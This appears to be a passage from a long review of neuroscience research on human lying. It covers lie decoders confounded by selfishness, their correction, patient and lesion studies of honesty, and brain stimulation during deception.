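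Some of this agreement comes from the method, because the researchers calculated the scores from medial prefrontal activity and then related them to activity in the same area. People whose ventral pattern was more "selfish" also told these white lies faster, which is somewhat more independent support. But the researchers compared scans from all rounds that offered points with scans from rounds that offered none, whether or not the person lied. The decoder may therefore distinguish only who would benefit from a chance to lie, which would be little help in finding a lie center.

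### Two people talking

A sender in a scanner chooses between two written messages, but most real deception happens in conversation. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Loss contexts enhance dorsolateral prefrontal interpersonal neural synchrony*, sat 34 pairs of strangers face to face and recorded brain activity in both people at once. They used functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the scalp to measure blood oxygen near the surface of the brain and lets people sit up and talk. One person had 15 seconds to recommend an option to the other, in rounds where the two could either win money or lose it.

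Misleading recommendations succeeded 92% of the time when the players were trying to avoid losses and 82% when they were trying to win. The researchers also measured synchrony, or how closely the two people's DLPFC signals rose and fell together compared with a period of rest. During successful deception, synchrony increased about twice as much in the loss rounds as in the winning rounds. In honest rounds and failed deceptions, synchrony did not differ between loss and winning rounds.

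Liu and colleagues say that synchrony predicts whether deception succeeds, but the prediction is weak. Their best model correctly classified 88% of the outcomes in the loss rounds and 80% in the winning rounds. Always guessing that the listener would accept the recommendation would have been right slightly more often in both. Deception also succeeded less often in pairs whose synchrony increased more during successful deceptions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that synchrony helps people deceive.

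Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the study also can't link synchrony to deception in particular. Only about 8% of the recommendations were honest, too few for a proper comparison. They also didn't record the speech, so they counted a recommendation as deceptive if it was bad for the listener, whatever the speaker said. A speaker could have misled the listener with a true remark, a false one, or just a confident tone.

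### Could the TPJ be the missing center?

The right TPJ is in one respect a stronger candidate for a deception center than the prefrontal regions discussed earlier, because its activity has accompanied both false and true messages meant to deceive. If it responded to deceptive intent and nothing else, it would be a center for deception in general.

But its activity doesn't accompany every kind of deception. It was missing from the pooled results of non-interactive experiments and from harmless lies, and it was higher for truths in Shuster and Levy's game. In another study described by Zheltyakova and colleagues, people played against a computer program, and regions involved in mentalizing were no more active when participants tried to manipulate the program than in a control task without manipulation.

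The TPJ is also active when people judge whether someone else is lying, without lying themselves. In a study by Harada (2009), 18 participants read short stories and judged whether a character was lying or whether an action was morally wrong. The TPJ on both sides was more active during the judgments about lying. Still, the region is unlikely to be specialized for deception, whether one's own or other people's. In *Cooperation and Deception Recruit Different Subsets of the Theory-of-Mind Network*, stories about cooperation produced more activity in several parts of the TPJ than stories about deception alone, and no part consistently showed the reverse.

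In the St. Petersburg replication, Zheltyakova and colleagues made a more direct comparison by laying their results over a map from a standard test of mentalizing. In that test, people read about someone whose belief is out of date, for example because an object moved while the person was away, and about photographs that are out of date in the same way. Regions that respond more to the beliefs than to the photographs are probably involved in thinking about minds. The activity in the TPJ, precuneus and superior temporal sulcus during deception fell inside these regions. As far as these scans can show, people use the same part of the TPJ to give someone a false belief as they do to understand that someone already has one.

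## A brain decoder that confused deception with selfishness

When researchers let people choose whether to lie, they usually make lying pay more than telling the truth. A person who lies is then also taking more money, often at someone else's expense. Differences in brain activity between lies and truths could therefore come from lying, selfishness, or both. Scanning more people doesn't show which, because lying and selfishness go together in all of them.

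Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, trained a decoder to recognize lies, then tested it on choices that were selfish but involved no lie. Psychologists would call this a test of discriminant validity, which a measure has if it responds only to what it is meant to measure.

Accuracy is a different property, as Lee and colleagues illustrate with pregnancy tests, which detect a hormone rather than pregnancy itself. The tests are very accurate in the general population, but some cancers also raise the hormone, so the tests perform poorly in a group that includes patients with those cancers. Measuring accuracy in the general population would not reveal this problem.

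Lie detection has long had this problem. In 1917 William Marston published a deception test based on blood pressure. In 2003 a National Research Council report on the polygraph, which Lee and colleagues quote, found that scientists were still raising many of the same questions about validity as Marston's critics had.

Jenkins, Zhu and Hsu (2016), in *Cognitive neuroscience of honesty and deception*, list what a person does before sending a message that may be deceptive. The sender has to understand the situation, predict what the receiver will do, value each outcome, and choose between competing motives. A selfish choice that involves no lie requires most of the same steps. Jenkins, Zhu and Hsu accept John-Dylan Haynes's argument that a lie detector could use any of these processes, even without a full theory of deception, if the process is selective and specific enough. Zhu and Hsu later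 worked on the 2024 study, which tested that condition.

### Two games with the same money

Forty young adults played two games in a scanner, always as the sender. As in the game Volz and colleagues used, the sender saw two ways to divide money and sent a message to a receiver, who chose between them without seeing the amounts. One option might give the sender $10 and the receiver $7, and the other the reverse.

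In the deception game, the sender could write "Option A will earn you more money than B" or the same sentence with the letters swapped. One message was true and the other false. In the control game, the sender chose between "I prefer that you choose option A" and the same message about option B. The researchers treated both as statements of preference, so neither counted as a lie.

They told the senders that receivers follow the message 78% of the time. In the example above, recommending the selfish option is worth $9.34 to the sender on average (0.78 × $10 + 0.22 × $7), and recommending the generous one is worth $7.66. These values are the same in both games. The 78% figure also meant that a sender who tried to deceive by telling the truth, as some in the earlier study may have done, would probably fail.

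Each game had 46 rounds with the same amounts of money, and the players' interests conflicted in 40 of them. In the other six, one option was better for both players, which let the researchers check that participants were paying attention. Senders believed they had a different receiver in every round, and they got no feedback, so they had no reputation to protect.

Lee and colleagues excluded seven people who made the same kind of choice in more than 90% of rounds in at least one game, because a decoder needs examples of both kinds. The results therefore don't cover people who almost always lie or almost never do. The remaining 33 recommended the selfish option 54.6% of the time when doing so required a lie and 61.9% of the time when it didn't. Some people evidently objected to lying itself, but they would probably have made most of the selfish recommendations even if no lie had been needed.

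People who lied more were not reliably more selfish in the control game (correlation 0.28). Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that lying and selfishness are partly separate, but the evidence is weak. With 33 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.6.

The control game may also contain a few lies. A sender who would much rather have the $10 but politely claims to prefer the other option is telling a white lie. This probably didn't happen often, because people who freely recommend the generous option usually do prefer it in some sense.

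### What the decoder detected

Like Davatzikos and colleagues, the researchers always tested the decoder on a person it had not trained on. In the easier version of the test, the decoder compared one averaged image of the person's lies with one of their truths. It correctly identified the lie image for 26 of the 33 people (78.8%), while guessing would be right half the time.

Single rounds are harder because there is no averaging to reduce the noise. Plain accuracy would also be misleading here, since anyone could score 70% on a person who lies in 70% of rounds by always guessing "lie". Lee and colleagues instead used the AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple interpretation:

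AUC = (lie–truth pairs in which the lie gets the higher score) ÷ (all lie–truth pairs)

The decoder's average AUC was 56.6%, where guessing gives 50% and a perfect decoder 100%, however often the person lies. A typical participant told about 22 lies and 18 truths, which makes 396 pairs of one lie and one truth. The decoder would rank about 224 of these pairs correctly, compared with 198 by guessing. This was statistically better than chance but would be nearly useless for judging a single answer. Decoders had reached accuracies of 78% and 88% on single answers in the two-card task, where lies and truths also required pressing different buttons.

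Even this small success depended on when the researchers measured the signal. They had timed their analysis to the sender's button press. At a reviewer's request, they repeated it from the start of each round, and the AUC fell to 50.6%, no better than guessing. The result surprised Lee and colleagues, who suggest that most of the useful signal occurs around the response. This is plausible, because senders took as long as they liked to decide.

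They then applied the same decoder, without retraining it, to the control game. A decoder that detected only lies should have performed at chance. Instead, it identified the image from selfish choices for 23 of the 33 people (69.7%), and its AUC on single rounds was 55.4%. Neither figure differed significantly from the corresponding figure for the deception game.

That comparison alone doesn't prove that the decoder worked equally well in both games. The results on averaged images differed by only three people, but a study of this size could easily miss a real difference. Better evidence comes from the control game, where the decoder gave reliably higher scores to selfish choices than to generous ones. When the researchers mixed lies from one game with selfish choices from the other, the decoder could not separate them.

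In hindsight this is not very surprising, because lying was the selfish choice whenever interests conflicted in the deception game, so the training data offered no way to separate lying from selfishness.

Other researchers might have found similar problems if they had looked. *Decoding the processing of lying using functional connectivity MRI* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2015) used correlations between activity in different brain regions to distinguish lying from truth-telling with 82.8% accuracy. Participants also completed blocks in which they gave the opposite of the true answer, without a strategy for deceiving anyone. These blocks would have made a good control, but the researchers trained and tested the decoder only on lying and truth-telling.

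### Four attempts at a repair

A decoder that responds to selfishness might still contain some information about lying. Lee and colleagues tried to recover it in four ways, all of which included data from the control game in training.

The most obvious fix was to exclude the brain areas that caused the problem. The researchers removed every voxel whose activity was significantly related to selfish choices in the control game and trained the decoder on the rest, but this made almost no difference. When they relaxed the significance threshold and removed more voxels, the decoder responded less to selfishness but also became worse at detecting lies.

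In another approach, called relabeling, they kept all the voxels and added the control rounds to the training data as further examples of truth-telling. Relabeling mostly changes where the decoder draws the line between lies and everything else. Selfish but honest choices fell on the truthful side of that line but still got higher scores than generous ones.

A third method used regression to remove selfishness from people's recorded choices. Each division of money appeared once in each game, so the researchers could pair rounds across the games. They removed the part of each person's lying that the matching control choices could predict, then trained the decoder on what remained. This too reduced the confound but made the decoder less accurate.

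It failed because it separated the behaviors without separating the brain signals. Lee and colleagues give the example of a signal that reflects the sum of two behaviors. A decoder that relies on this signal will predict both, even if the behaviors are uncorrelated. Researchers could instead use regression to remove the confound from the brain data, but then they would be training a decoder on cleaned scans and using it on a new person's uncleaned ones. The decoder would rely on voxels that seemed free of the confound only because the regression had removed it.

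The fourth method, which they call dual-goal tuning, worked much better. It leaves the voxels and the labels alone and changes the decoder's weights.

### Removing a direction instead of a region

Like the logistic regression in the card studies, this decoder adds up weighted signals to get a score, but it has one weight for every voxel. We call the list of weights w. A second list, C, contains the covariance between each voxel's activity and people's choices in the control game. The covariance is positive if the voxel tends to be more active when people are selfish, and negative if it tends to be less active.

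Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives C·w, known as the dot product. If it is positive, the decoder tends to give higher scores to selfish choices in the control game, even though nobody is lying. The correction is

w' = w − λ((C·w)/(C·C))C

where w' is the new list of weights and λ controls how much to subtract. The fraction measures how much of the selfishness pattern is present in the original weights. When λ is 1, subtracting that amount makes C·w' exactly zero.

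An invented example with two voxels shows how this works. Suppose that w = (3, 1), C = (1, 1) and λ = 1. Then C·w = 3 + 1 = 4 and C·C = 1 + 1 = 2, so the fraction is 2, and

w' = (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1)

The new score is the activity of the first voxel minus that of the second. If a selfish choice raises activity in both voxels by one unit, the old score rises by 4, but the new one doesn't change, because the increases cancel. If a lie raises activity in the first voxel by three units and in the second by one, the new score still rises by 2.

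Both voxels respond to selfishness, so deleting the confounded voxels would have left nothing. The information about lying is in the difference between the two voxels, which a method that can only keep or delete whole voxels cannot use. A real brain image has thousands of voxels, and one can think of w and C as directions in a space with one dimension per voxel. The correction turns w until it is at a right angle to C.

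The correction can make lies harder to detect, because the direction it removes may contain part of the signal for lying. In the example, the lie used to raise the score by 10 and now raises it by only 2. The smaller weights also reduce the noise, but not by enough to make up for the weaker signal. If the two voxels are equally noisy and their noise is independent, the lie stands out from the noise less than half as well as before.

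With real data, researchers have to estimate C from one group of people and use it on someone else. Noise in the estimate tends to make C·C too large, which makes the fraction too small, so a λ of 1 usually removes too little. Lee and colleagues therefore expected λ to be greater than 1 and tuned it using only the people in the training set.

The map of weights looks almost the same before and after the correction, with strong positive weights in several parts of the prefrontal cortex and negative ones in the precuneus. Nobody could have detected the confound by judging whether the regions on the map seemed plausible. The correction requires only activity and choices from two suitable tasks, so in principle it could also work on decoders for language models.

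### What survived the correction

The corrected decoder lost very little of its ability to detect lies, and its scores in the control game were no longer related to selfishness (correlation −0.007). Its results on single rounds, measured by AUC, compare with the original as follows:

| What the decoder had to distinguish | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Lies from truths in the deception game | 56.6% | 56.0% |
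| Selfish from generous choices in the control game | 55.4% | no better than guessing |
| Lies from merely selfish choices | no better than guessing | 53.3% |

The middle row alone would only weakly support the correction, because a small study can miss a relationship that exists. Lee and colleagues therefore put more weight on the last row, where the decoder had to succeed at telling lies from merely selfish choices. The corrected decoder did this better than chance, and significantly better than the original decoder and the other three repairs.

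With an AUC of 53.3%, the decoder still ranks only about 53 of every 100 pairs correctly. The lies and the selfish choices also came from different games, so some of this small advantage could reflect the wording of the messages or the difficulty of the game. Comparing true messages from the deception game with generous ones from the control game would test this. If the corrected decoder also gave the true messages higher scores, it would be responding to the game as well as to the lie. The original decoder failed to separate lies from selfish choices, which is some evidence against a large effect of the game.

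To locate the remaining signal, the researchers trained a separate decoder on each small sphere of 33 voxels throughout the brain. Before any correction, they could detect lies from activity in areas including the superior frontal gyrus, the anterior cingulate, the DLPFC, the precuneus and parts of the visual cortex. Many of these areas also carried information about selfishness in the control game. The proportion of voxels affected ranged from 18% to 88%, depending on how strong a relationship the researchers required.

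After the correction, the tip of the left occipital lobe, a visual area, no longer predicted lies, but the superior frontal gyrus and the anterior cingulate still did. This seems reasonable, since deception is unlikely to arise in the visual cortex. The visual area may have predicted lies earlier only because people about to make a selfish choice look at different numbers on the screen.

In the full results, the larger cluster in the left occipital cortex kept 64% of its voxels after the correction, slightly more than the superior frontal gyrus (60%) but less than the anterior cingulate (77%) and the left DLPFC (80%). Surviving the correction is therefore not good evidence that a region is involved in deception, because it would also implicate much of the visual cortex.

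These percentages are also probably too high. The researchers counted a voxel as surviving if it passed a lenient threshold, with no correction for the number of voxels tested. They had also selected these voxels for predicting lies in the same 33 people, so some would have passed again by luck.

### Is the remaining signal about deception?

There is a reasonable case that the corrected decoder detects lying itself. It worked on people it had not trained on, in a game where they chose freely whether to lie, and it could separate lies from equally selfish choices. The superior frontal gyrus and anterior cingulate also appear in pooled studies of lying. The result counts against the most skeptical view of lie decoders, that they detect only self-interest.

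But the correction removes only what the two games have in common. Lee and colleagues note that the remaining processes need not be "unique" to deception. Only the deception game requires the sender to work out which message is true. A sender who decides to lie may also have to hold back the true message, or may worry more about making a bad impression. Each of these processes could distinguish a lie from a selfish preference, but each also occurs in situations that don't involve lying.

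A decoder might also mistake effort for deception, as Feng, Hung and Hsieh warn in *Detecting spontaneous deception in the brain*. They designed a task in which lying and telling the truth were equally difficult. Lee and colleagues' control game matches the money but not necessarily the difficulty, so a signal of effort might remain.

More control tasks could help to settle this. Researchers could match one to the deception game for effort, another for conflict between responses and a third for worry about other people's opinions, then remove the pattern associated with each. The decoder's accuracy should fall toward chance as more patterns are removed if general processes explain its success, but should stay above chance if the brain has a lie center with a measurable signal. Since the AUC is only 56% after one correction, a study would need many more than 33 people to tell these outcomes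 apart.

Research on connections between brain regions gives some support to the general explanation. *Prefrontal connections express individual differences in intrinsic resistance* reports that people's honesty-related values predicted how strongly parts of their prefrontal cortex interacted during a truth-telling task, but a further analysis suggested that these interactions were not specific to decisions about honesty. The signal may also change with what people stand to gain, since Yin, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond monetary incentives*, report that activity patterns in the medial prefrontal cortex, the DLPFC and the caudate during deception depend on context. The decoder that Lee and colleagues corrected for selfishness about money might therefore fail on lies told for other reasons.

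If the brain had a large lie center with a strong signal, the original decoder should have detected lies easily and failed on the control game, because the center would have been active only when people lied. A small center could still have been missed, as in the pooled scans, because Lee and colleagues blurred their images over about 8 millimeters and needed a pattern that held across people.

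## Patients who lie less and patients who lie more

Scans and decoders cannot show whether people need a particular brain region to lie, so researchers have also studied patients in whom part of the brain no longer works properly. To reveal a lie center, a patient would have to fail at lying, succeed at telling the truth, and do well on a task that was as demanding as lying but involved no lies. The third requirement is necessary because mild damage to almost any general process tends to affect the hardest tasks first.

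Such patients would be hard to find even if a lie center existed, because researchers can't choose where a stroke or tumor occurs. Glascher (2012) studied 344 people with damage confined to one part of the brain, whose cases had been collected over several decades. In 165 of them, the damage included the prefrontal cortex. People with damage to the DLPFC or the anterior cingulate tended to have trouble inhibiting responses, monitoring conflict and switching between tasks. Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and to neighboring areas instead affected decisions about value. These results strengthen the case that the DLPFC activity seen during lies reflects executive control, because people evidently need the region for control in tasks that don't involve lying.

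Damage to different parts of the same brain region can also have different effects. Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues studied 25 people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the lower inner side of the frontal lobes, along with 15 people with damage elsewhere and 40 healthy people. Participants could rest or squeeze a handgrip to earn rewards for themselves or for someone else. People with ventromedial damage were less willing to work for others, but the effect depended on which part of the region was damaged, and damage near the midline was associated with antisocial behavior. The result of a study with only a handful of patients could therefore depend on where their injuries happened to be.

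Over time, other regions may take over some of the work of damaged tissue, so a patient who lies normally years after a stroke may once have relied on that tissue to lie. Damage in one place can also disrupt distant regions connected to it, so a patient's lying may change even if the damaged tissue played no direct part in it.

### Trouble lying on request

Most of the patient research on lying involves Parkinson's disease rather than damage confined to one part of the brain. Parkinson's kills cells that produce dopamine, a chemical messenger, which disturbs the prefrontal cortex and deeper structures involved in movement and reward. Since the early twentieth century, researchers have described the typical Parkinson's personality as cautious and inflexible, and patients also have a reputation for honesty.

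In 2009 Nobuhito Abe and colleagues tested whether this reputation came from difficulty with lying by comparing 32 patients with 20 healthy people. Abe's *2009 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* describes the task. Participants memorized 48 photographs of living things and objects, then saw them again mixed with 48 new ones. Four people appeared on video in random order and asked whether the participant had seen each picture before. Participants answered aloud and were instructed to always lie to one of the four and tell the truth to the other three.

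The patients were significantly worse at lying than the healthy group. The researchers also scanned the patients at rest with positron emission tomography (PET), using a radioactive form of sugar to measure how much energy each part of the brain used. Patients who had more trouble lying tended to have lower metabolism in the left DLPFC and the right anterior prefrontal cortex. Abe concluded that the patients' apparent honesty might come from poor frontal lobe function, and that the frontal lobe is directly involved in lying.

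The correlation supports this better than a scan of healthy people could, because it links weaker function in a region to worse performance. But it still compares one patient with another, and a patient whose prefrontal cortex is more severely affected may have other changes that make lying difficult. *Human moral decision-making through the lens of Parkinson's disease* (Ponsi, Scattolin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the severity of the patients' cognitive deficits did not explain the result, which makes general decline a less likely explanation.

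Trouble switching between rules could also explain the deficit. To lie correctly, a participant had to recall the picture, recognize the questioner, remember the rule for that person, and reverse the answer. If the four questioners shared the pictures equally, only about 24 of the 96 answers should have been lies, so participants had to keep changing rules. A natural control would have patients openly give the opposite answer to one questioner. If they had just as much trouble with that, the deficit would not be specific to lying.

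Other findings in the review by Ponsi and colleagues suggest that Parkinson's disease impairs several processes useful to a liar. Patients do worse on tests of mentalizing. They also have trouble imagining how events might have gone differently, and in one study they did poorly on a task that required planning how to deceive someone. Any of these impairments could make real lies harder to tell, although denying a photograph on cue requires little planning or mentalizing.

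Mameli and colleagues found the same difficulty with a version of the guilty knowledge test, in which participants lied or told the truth about whether they had previously chosen a picture. People with Parkinson's disease and people with essential tremor, another movement disorder, were worse at lying than healthy people. The researchers suggested that both conditions disturb the circuits connecting the frontal lobes with deeper brain structures.

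There is a little evidence that an illness can affect movement without interfering with such a test. In *Patients affected by functional motor symptoms are not liars*, Demartini, Ferrucci and colleagues (2017) gave a guilty knowledge task to 13 people with functional motor symptoms (problems such as tremor or weakness that no structural disease explains) and found that they could lie as well as 14 healthy people. Groups this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

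Doctors sometimes suspect these patients of faking. The task Demartini and colleagues used measured the ability to lie, and someone who can lie normally may be perfectly honest or may lie constantly. The patients' normal performance therefore doesn't support the researchers' argument that clinicians should regard them as genuine, though there may be other good reasons to believe them.

### Little interest in cheating

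The 2009 study also measured only the ability to lie, because participants lied only when told to. In *Do Patients With Parkinson's Disease Exhibit Reduced Cheating Behavior?* (2018), Abe, Kawasaki and colleagues therefore gave 32 patients and 20 healthy people a chance to cheat. On each of 20 trials, participants privately guessed whether a star would appear on the left or right of a screen, saw where it appeared, and reported whether they had been right. Anyone who reported more correct guesses than past participants had on average would get a book coupon worth 500 yen, or about $5.

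Healthy participants reported guessing right 63.3% of the time, and patients 51.7%. If both groups really guessed right half the time, the healthy group reported about 27% of its wrong guesses as correct, and the patients about 3%. The patients' average did not differ significantly from 50%, but with 32 people, that average is uncertain by about five percentage points in either direction, so the patients may still have cheated a little.

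The researchers also looked for individuals with implausibly high scores, meaning at least 15 correct out of 20 guesses. An honest guesser would reach 15 about 2% of the time. Four of the 20 healthy people did, as did one of the 32 patients. If all 32 patients were honest, there would be roughly an even chance of at least one reaching 15 by luck, so that patient may not have cheated. Luck is a much less likely explanation for four out of 20. Still, the difference between the groups on this measure is not quite statistically significant by itself (an exact test gives a probability of about 0.07), and the averages are better evidence that the groups differed.

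Abe and colleagues think the patients cheated less because the prospect of a reward tempted them less. This would fit the link between cheating and the nucleus accumbens in healthy people. They cite earlier studies in which Parkinson's patients made unusual choices in gambling tasks and in tasks where they had to work for rewards. In another study, the eyes of apathetic patients responded less to the offer of money. If the reward explanation is right, the disease affects the inclination to lie through a process that isn't specific to lying, and patients should also put less effort into earning money honestly.

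Difficulty producing lies seems a less likely explanation here than in the photograph task. Participants only had to say that a wrong guess was right, at their own pace, with no second rule to remember. Patients with worse scores on a short test of frontal lobe function did not cheat noticeably less (correlation −0.12). Abe and colleagues conclude that executive problems don't explain the result.

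That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The patients averaged 16.7 out of 18 on the frontal test, and their scores varied so little that they could hardly have predicted anything. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.45 and 0.24. The patients also scored significantly lower than the healthy participants, who averaged 17.5.

Medication is a bigger problem, as Abe and colleagues acknowledge. The patients took the test while on their usual treatment, which for most people with Parkinson's includes levodopa, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine. Too little or too much dopamine can impair performance, and the researchers say that levodopa might have caused the whole effect. Patients on higher doses did not cheat detectably more or less, but only comparing the same patients on and off the drug could settle this. The study also did not measure how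 the patients' reward systems were working, so the researchers inferred that temptation was weaker from what the disease usually does.

Another possibility is that patients want to protect their self-image. Abe and colleagues suggest that people who already feel devalued by their illness might avoid cheating so as not to feel worse. They did not measure apathy or pessimism, which might have helped distinguish this explanation from a lack of interest in the coupon.

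The patients may also simply have been more moral, though some evidence goes against this as a general explanation. Ponsi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Parkinson's patients made more selfish choices than healthy people when they read about highly emotional everyday dilemmas. The choices were hypothetical, and a selfish person can still be strict about lying, but the result suggests that the disease does not make people more moral in every way.

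### Patients with a gambling problem

Some people with Parkinson's disease gamble, shop or eat compulsively, and doctors link these behaviors to an overactive dopamine system and to dopamine medication. According to Ponsi and colleagues, patients with a gambling problem release more dopamine than other patients when they win. This release happens in the ventral striatum, an area that includes the nucleus accumbens. None of the patients in the 2018 cheating study had such an addiction.

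If a weak response to reward makes people less likely to cheat, a strong response should make them more likely to cheat. Brusa and colleagues found that patients with pathological gambling scored higher than other patients on three scales of a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. The review calls these scales lying, lying frequency and defensive behavior. It also mentions one patient with a related disease and a history of addiction who scored very high on a different lie scale and tried to hide the problem behavior.

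Ponsi and colleagues describe a "hypo-honest" group of patients who deceive more often than others, but the evidence for this is weak. It comes from questionnaire scales that psychologists use mainly to detect people who describe themselves too favorably. A high score may come from shame or poor self-knowledge, and doesn't show that someone would lie for money. People with a gambling problem also have more to hide, so they may lie because of the gambling rather than because of dopamine's effect on honesty. Giving the star-guessing task to patients with and without a gambling problem would be a much better test.

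### Honesty after damage to the DLPFC

In the most important lesion study of honesty, patients with damage to the DLPFC lied more, whereas they should lie less if the region were necessary for lying. *Damage to dorsolateral prefrontal cortex affects tradeoffs between honesty and self-interest* (Zhu, 2014) compared patients with DLPFC damage, mostly on the left side, with patients with orbitofrontal damage and with healthy people. Participants played economic games in which they could gain money at another person's expense. In some games, the selfish choice meant sending a false message. In a dictator game, participants decided how to share money with an anonymous person, without any opportunity to lie.

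The three groups were about equally generous in the dictator game, but the patients with DLPFC damage were more willing to send a false message when they had to do so to gain money. The patients with orbitofrontal damage did not show this change, so frontal lobe damage in general does not explain it.

A simple model shows why the second game is so useful:

advantage of lying = m × (own gain) − a × (other person's loss) − h

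Here m is how much a person cares about the money, a is how much they care about the other person's loss, and h is their reluctance to lie. A person lies if the total is positive. When no lie is needed, the total doesn't include h.

Suppose a selfish choice gains someone $5 and costs another person $5, with m = 1, a = 0.5 and h = 4. In the dictator game the total is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, so this person takes the money. If taking it requires a lie, the total falls to −1.5, and the person tells the truth. If an injury lowers h to 1, the total becomes 1.5 and the person lies, but the choice in the dictator game stays the same. A change in m or a would normally affect both games.

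The patients with DLPFC damage behaved as if h had become smaller, so greed alone does not explain their extra lies. In the same model, the reward explanation is that m is smaller in the Parkinson's patients and larger in the gamblers.

Jenkins and colleagues interpret the lesion result as evidence that people need cognitive control to be honest when lying would pay. This supports the idea that honesty takes willpower. It fits less well with Greene and Paxton's scans, in which honest people showed no extra DLPFC activity when they passed up a chance to cheat. Perhaps the DLPFC helps people take honesty into account without effort that a scanner can detect.

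A more ordinary explanation is that people with DLPFC damage may have trouble keeping track of which message is true. Only a player who sends messages has to work this out and remember it while comparing sums of money. Patients who lose track will probably choose by the money and seem to care less about honesty, even if their values haven't changed. Asking them afterward which messages had been false would help to separate the two explanations.

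Proposing an honesty center instead would also be a mistake. The review *Neuroanatomy and Neurophysiology of the Corrupt-Prone Brain* links the DLPFC to honest behavior and resistance to bribery, but suggests that corruption may come from an imbalance across a network rather than from a single region. Another reason for caution is that damage to the DLPFC in Glascher's patients also affected tasks with no moral content.

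### Can one region serve both?

The Parkinson's and lesion studies measured different things, so their seemingly opposite results need not conflict. The Parkinson's study measured the ability to lie on request, and patients whose left DLPFC was less active had more trouble doing so. The lesion study measured the inclination to lie when honesty was also an option, and patients with damage to the DLPFC, also mostly on the left, lied more. Executive control could contribute to both. A person might use it to give weight to honesty when deciding what to say and, after deciding to lie, to keep the lie consistent. Jenkins and colleagues similarly suggest that honesty and deception may both need control, but at different stages.

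On this account, damage to the DLPFC should make people choose to lie more often but do it less well. Whether their lying is noticeably worse would depend on how hard the lie is. Patients in Zhu's game only had to send a false message, so a moderate loss of ability would hardly matter. Patients in the photograph task had to keep track of four questioners and two rules, so a small loss might cause many errors.

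The explanation is plausible, but the studies support it only indirectly. They involved different diseases, tasks and measures of damage. Parkinson's disease affects much more than the DLPFC. The patients in the photograph task had low metabolism in a region that was still working, while Zhu's patients had lost tissue. None of these studies gave the same patients both kinds of task. If people with DLPFC damage could lie on request as accurately as anyone else, the difficulty Parkinson's patients have with lying would need another explanation. The idea of a moral default also predicts that the same injury would make some people more honest, which group averages can't test. Researchers have tried to test the causal role of the right DLPFC more directly by stimulating it in healthy people.

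None of these studies describes a lesion that eliminates lying and spares everything else. The Parkinson's patients had difficulty lying, but their disease also affects movement, planning and motivation. The patients with DLPFC damage lied more than other people, so at least simple lies do not require an intact DLPFC.

The lack of such a case is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a patient who lost the ability to lie might go unnoticed. People who suddenly can't recognize faces notice and go to a doctor, but someone who could no longer lie might not find out for some time, and might not complain. Doctors would probably miss it too. The standard tests that Abe and colleagues gave their patients cover memory span, attention and frontal lobe function, and none involves telling a lie. If a lie center had a copy in each hemisphere, a stroke on one side might also leave the ability intact.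 To search systematically, researchers would have to give a large group of patients like Glascher's several kinds of lying task, each matched with an equally difficult task that involved no deception.

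## What happens when the brain is stimulated during lying

Researchers can use a magnetic coil to stimulate a chosen part of a healthy brain through the scalp, which briefly changes its activity. They can then compare how the same person lies with and without stimulation. With a stroke, researchers can't choose which area is damaged, and the rest of the brain may have had years to adapt. If there were a lie center that the coil could reach, disrupting it should make lying harder and change little else.

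### Pulses and currents

In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a researcher sends a brief pulse of electricity through a coil held against the head. The pulse changes the magnetic field around the coil, which makes a current flow in the cortex underneath and causes neurons to fire. One pulse disturbs processing only for a moment, so researchers can time it to a particular stage of an answer. A series of pulses can leave the tissue more or less excitable for minutes, depending on the rhythm.

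Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak, steady current, usually one or two milliamps, between two electrodes on the scalp. The current changes how readily neurons fire but does not make them fire by itself. According to *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection*, the positive electrode (anode) raises excitability in the cortex beneath it, and the negative electrode (cathode) lowers it. Control groups get a sham version that switches off after a few seconds, once people have felt the itch the current causes.

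Neither method is spatially exact. The electrodes are often sponges measuring 5 by 7 centimeters, and the current also affects tissue under the second electrode and in between. TMS is more focused, but the neurons it activates also affect connected regions. In many studies, researchers position the coil or electrodes by measuring the skull, which often misses the intended spot. Both methods act mainly on cortex near the skull, so they are poorly suited to testing the insula, the region that pooled brain scans most consistently link to lying.

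### Speeding up and slowing down lies

Most early studies measured people's ability to lie, usually by how quickly they lied. *Lie-specific involvement of dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in deception* (Priori and colleagues, 2008) reported that applying tDCS to the DLPFC of 15 volunteers slowed their lies relative to their truthful answers. In 2010, a team that included Francesca Mameli, one of the same researchers, stimulated the DLPFC again and found that people lied faster about general knowledge but not about personal facts.

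Karim, Braun and Birbaumer, in *The truth about lying* (2010), had 44 volunteers act out stealing money and then face an interrogation. Lowering excitability at the front of the prefrontal cortex made the volunteers better at lying. They lied faster, felt less guilty and showed a weaker skin response, but told the truth no faster or slower. Raising excitability had no effect. The paper concludes that this region has a pivotal role in deception. If so, the region hinders lying, perhaps through guilt, since inhibiting a region that produced lies should make people worse at lying.

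In *Modulation of Untruthful Responses with Non-Invasive Brain Stimulation*, Fecteau, Boggio and colleagues (2013) divided 36 students into three groups of 12. One group had the anode over the right DLPFC and the cathode over the left, another had the reverse, and the third had sham stimulation. In a task based on the first scanning study of lying, the students answered questions about their day truthfully or falsely. Lies took 449 milliseconds longer than truths in the sham group, but only 185 milliseconds longer in the group with the anode on the right. The students also lied about the best film and show they had seen. When they had memorized the lies beforehand, the delay was 166 milliseconds in the sham group and 10 or less in both stimulated groups. When they made up the lies on the spot, only the group with the anode on the left differed reliably from the sham group.

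Fecteau and colleagues conclude that different kinds of lies depend differently on the two hemispheres. But on the questions about the day, the two stimulated groups did not differ significantly, so the data don't establish that the side mattered. A smaller gap between lies and truths could also mean that people told the truth more slowly, rather than lied faster. *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* (2020), by Sánchez and colleagues, reports something similar. Stimulating the right inferior frontal cortex made lies and truths more alike by disrupting truth-telling, with no effect on lies.

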